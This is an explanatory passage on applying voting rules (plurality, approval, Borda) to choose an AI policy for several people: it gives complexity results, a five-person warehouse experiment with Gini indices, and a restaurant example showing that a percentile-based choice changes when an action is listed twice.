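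Voting rules that are easy to compute for a short list of options can become hard when the options are policies. Under plurality, the agent looks for a policy that is optimal for as many people as possible. Each person may have many optimal policies, so the agent has to find the largest group of people who have one in common. This is NP-hard, and no efficient method can guarantee a score within a factor of about √*n* of the best unless P = NP. Approval voting is easy if people approve every policy that they prefer to 37% of the policy space by volume, since at least one policy then has everyone's approval. It is NP-hard if they approve only policies that they prefer to more than 7/8 of the space. It is not known whether the Borda count is hard to compute, but a policy that everyone prefers to a share *q* of the space has at least *q* times the highest possible Borda score. For moderate numbers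 of people, general-purpose optimisation software can handle the hard rules.

In a test with five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the policy with the highest shared percentile gave them almost equal rewards, with a Gini index of 0.02 (0 is perfect equality). Borda also scored 0.02, while maximising total reward scored 0.44. But the researchers had given people reward scales of random size and then measured equality after rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1. If the larger rewards had reflected higher stakes, giving those people more weight would have been reasonable.

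Volumes also depend on how the developer lists the actions. Suppose the assistant's list includes the first restaurant twice, under two names. The triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and policies that visit that restaurant often now fill most of its volume. The flatmate who dislikes the restaurant therefore prefers an equal division to 74% of the volume, while the other two each prefer an equal division to only 30%. To equalise the three percentiles, the assistant would send everyone to the first restaurant in 53% of weeks instead of 33%, although nobody's preferences have changed.
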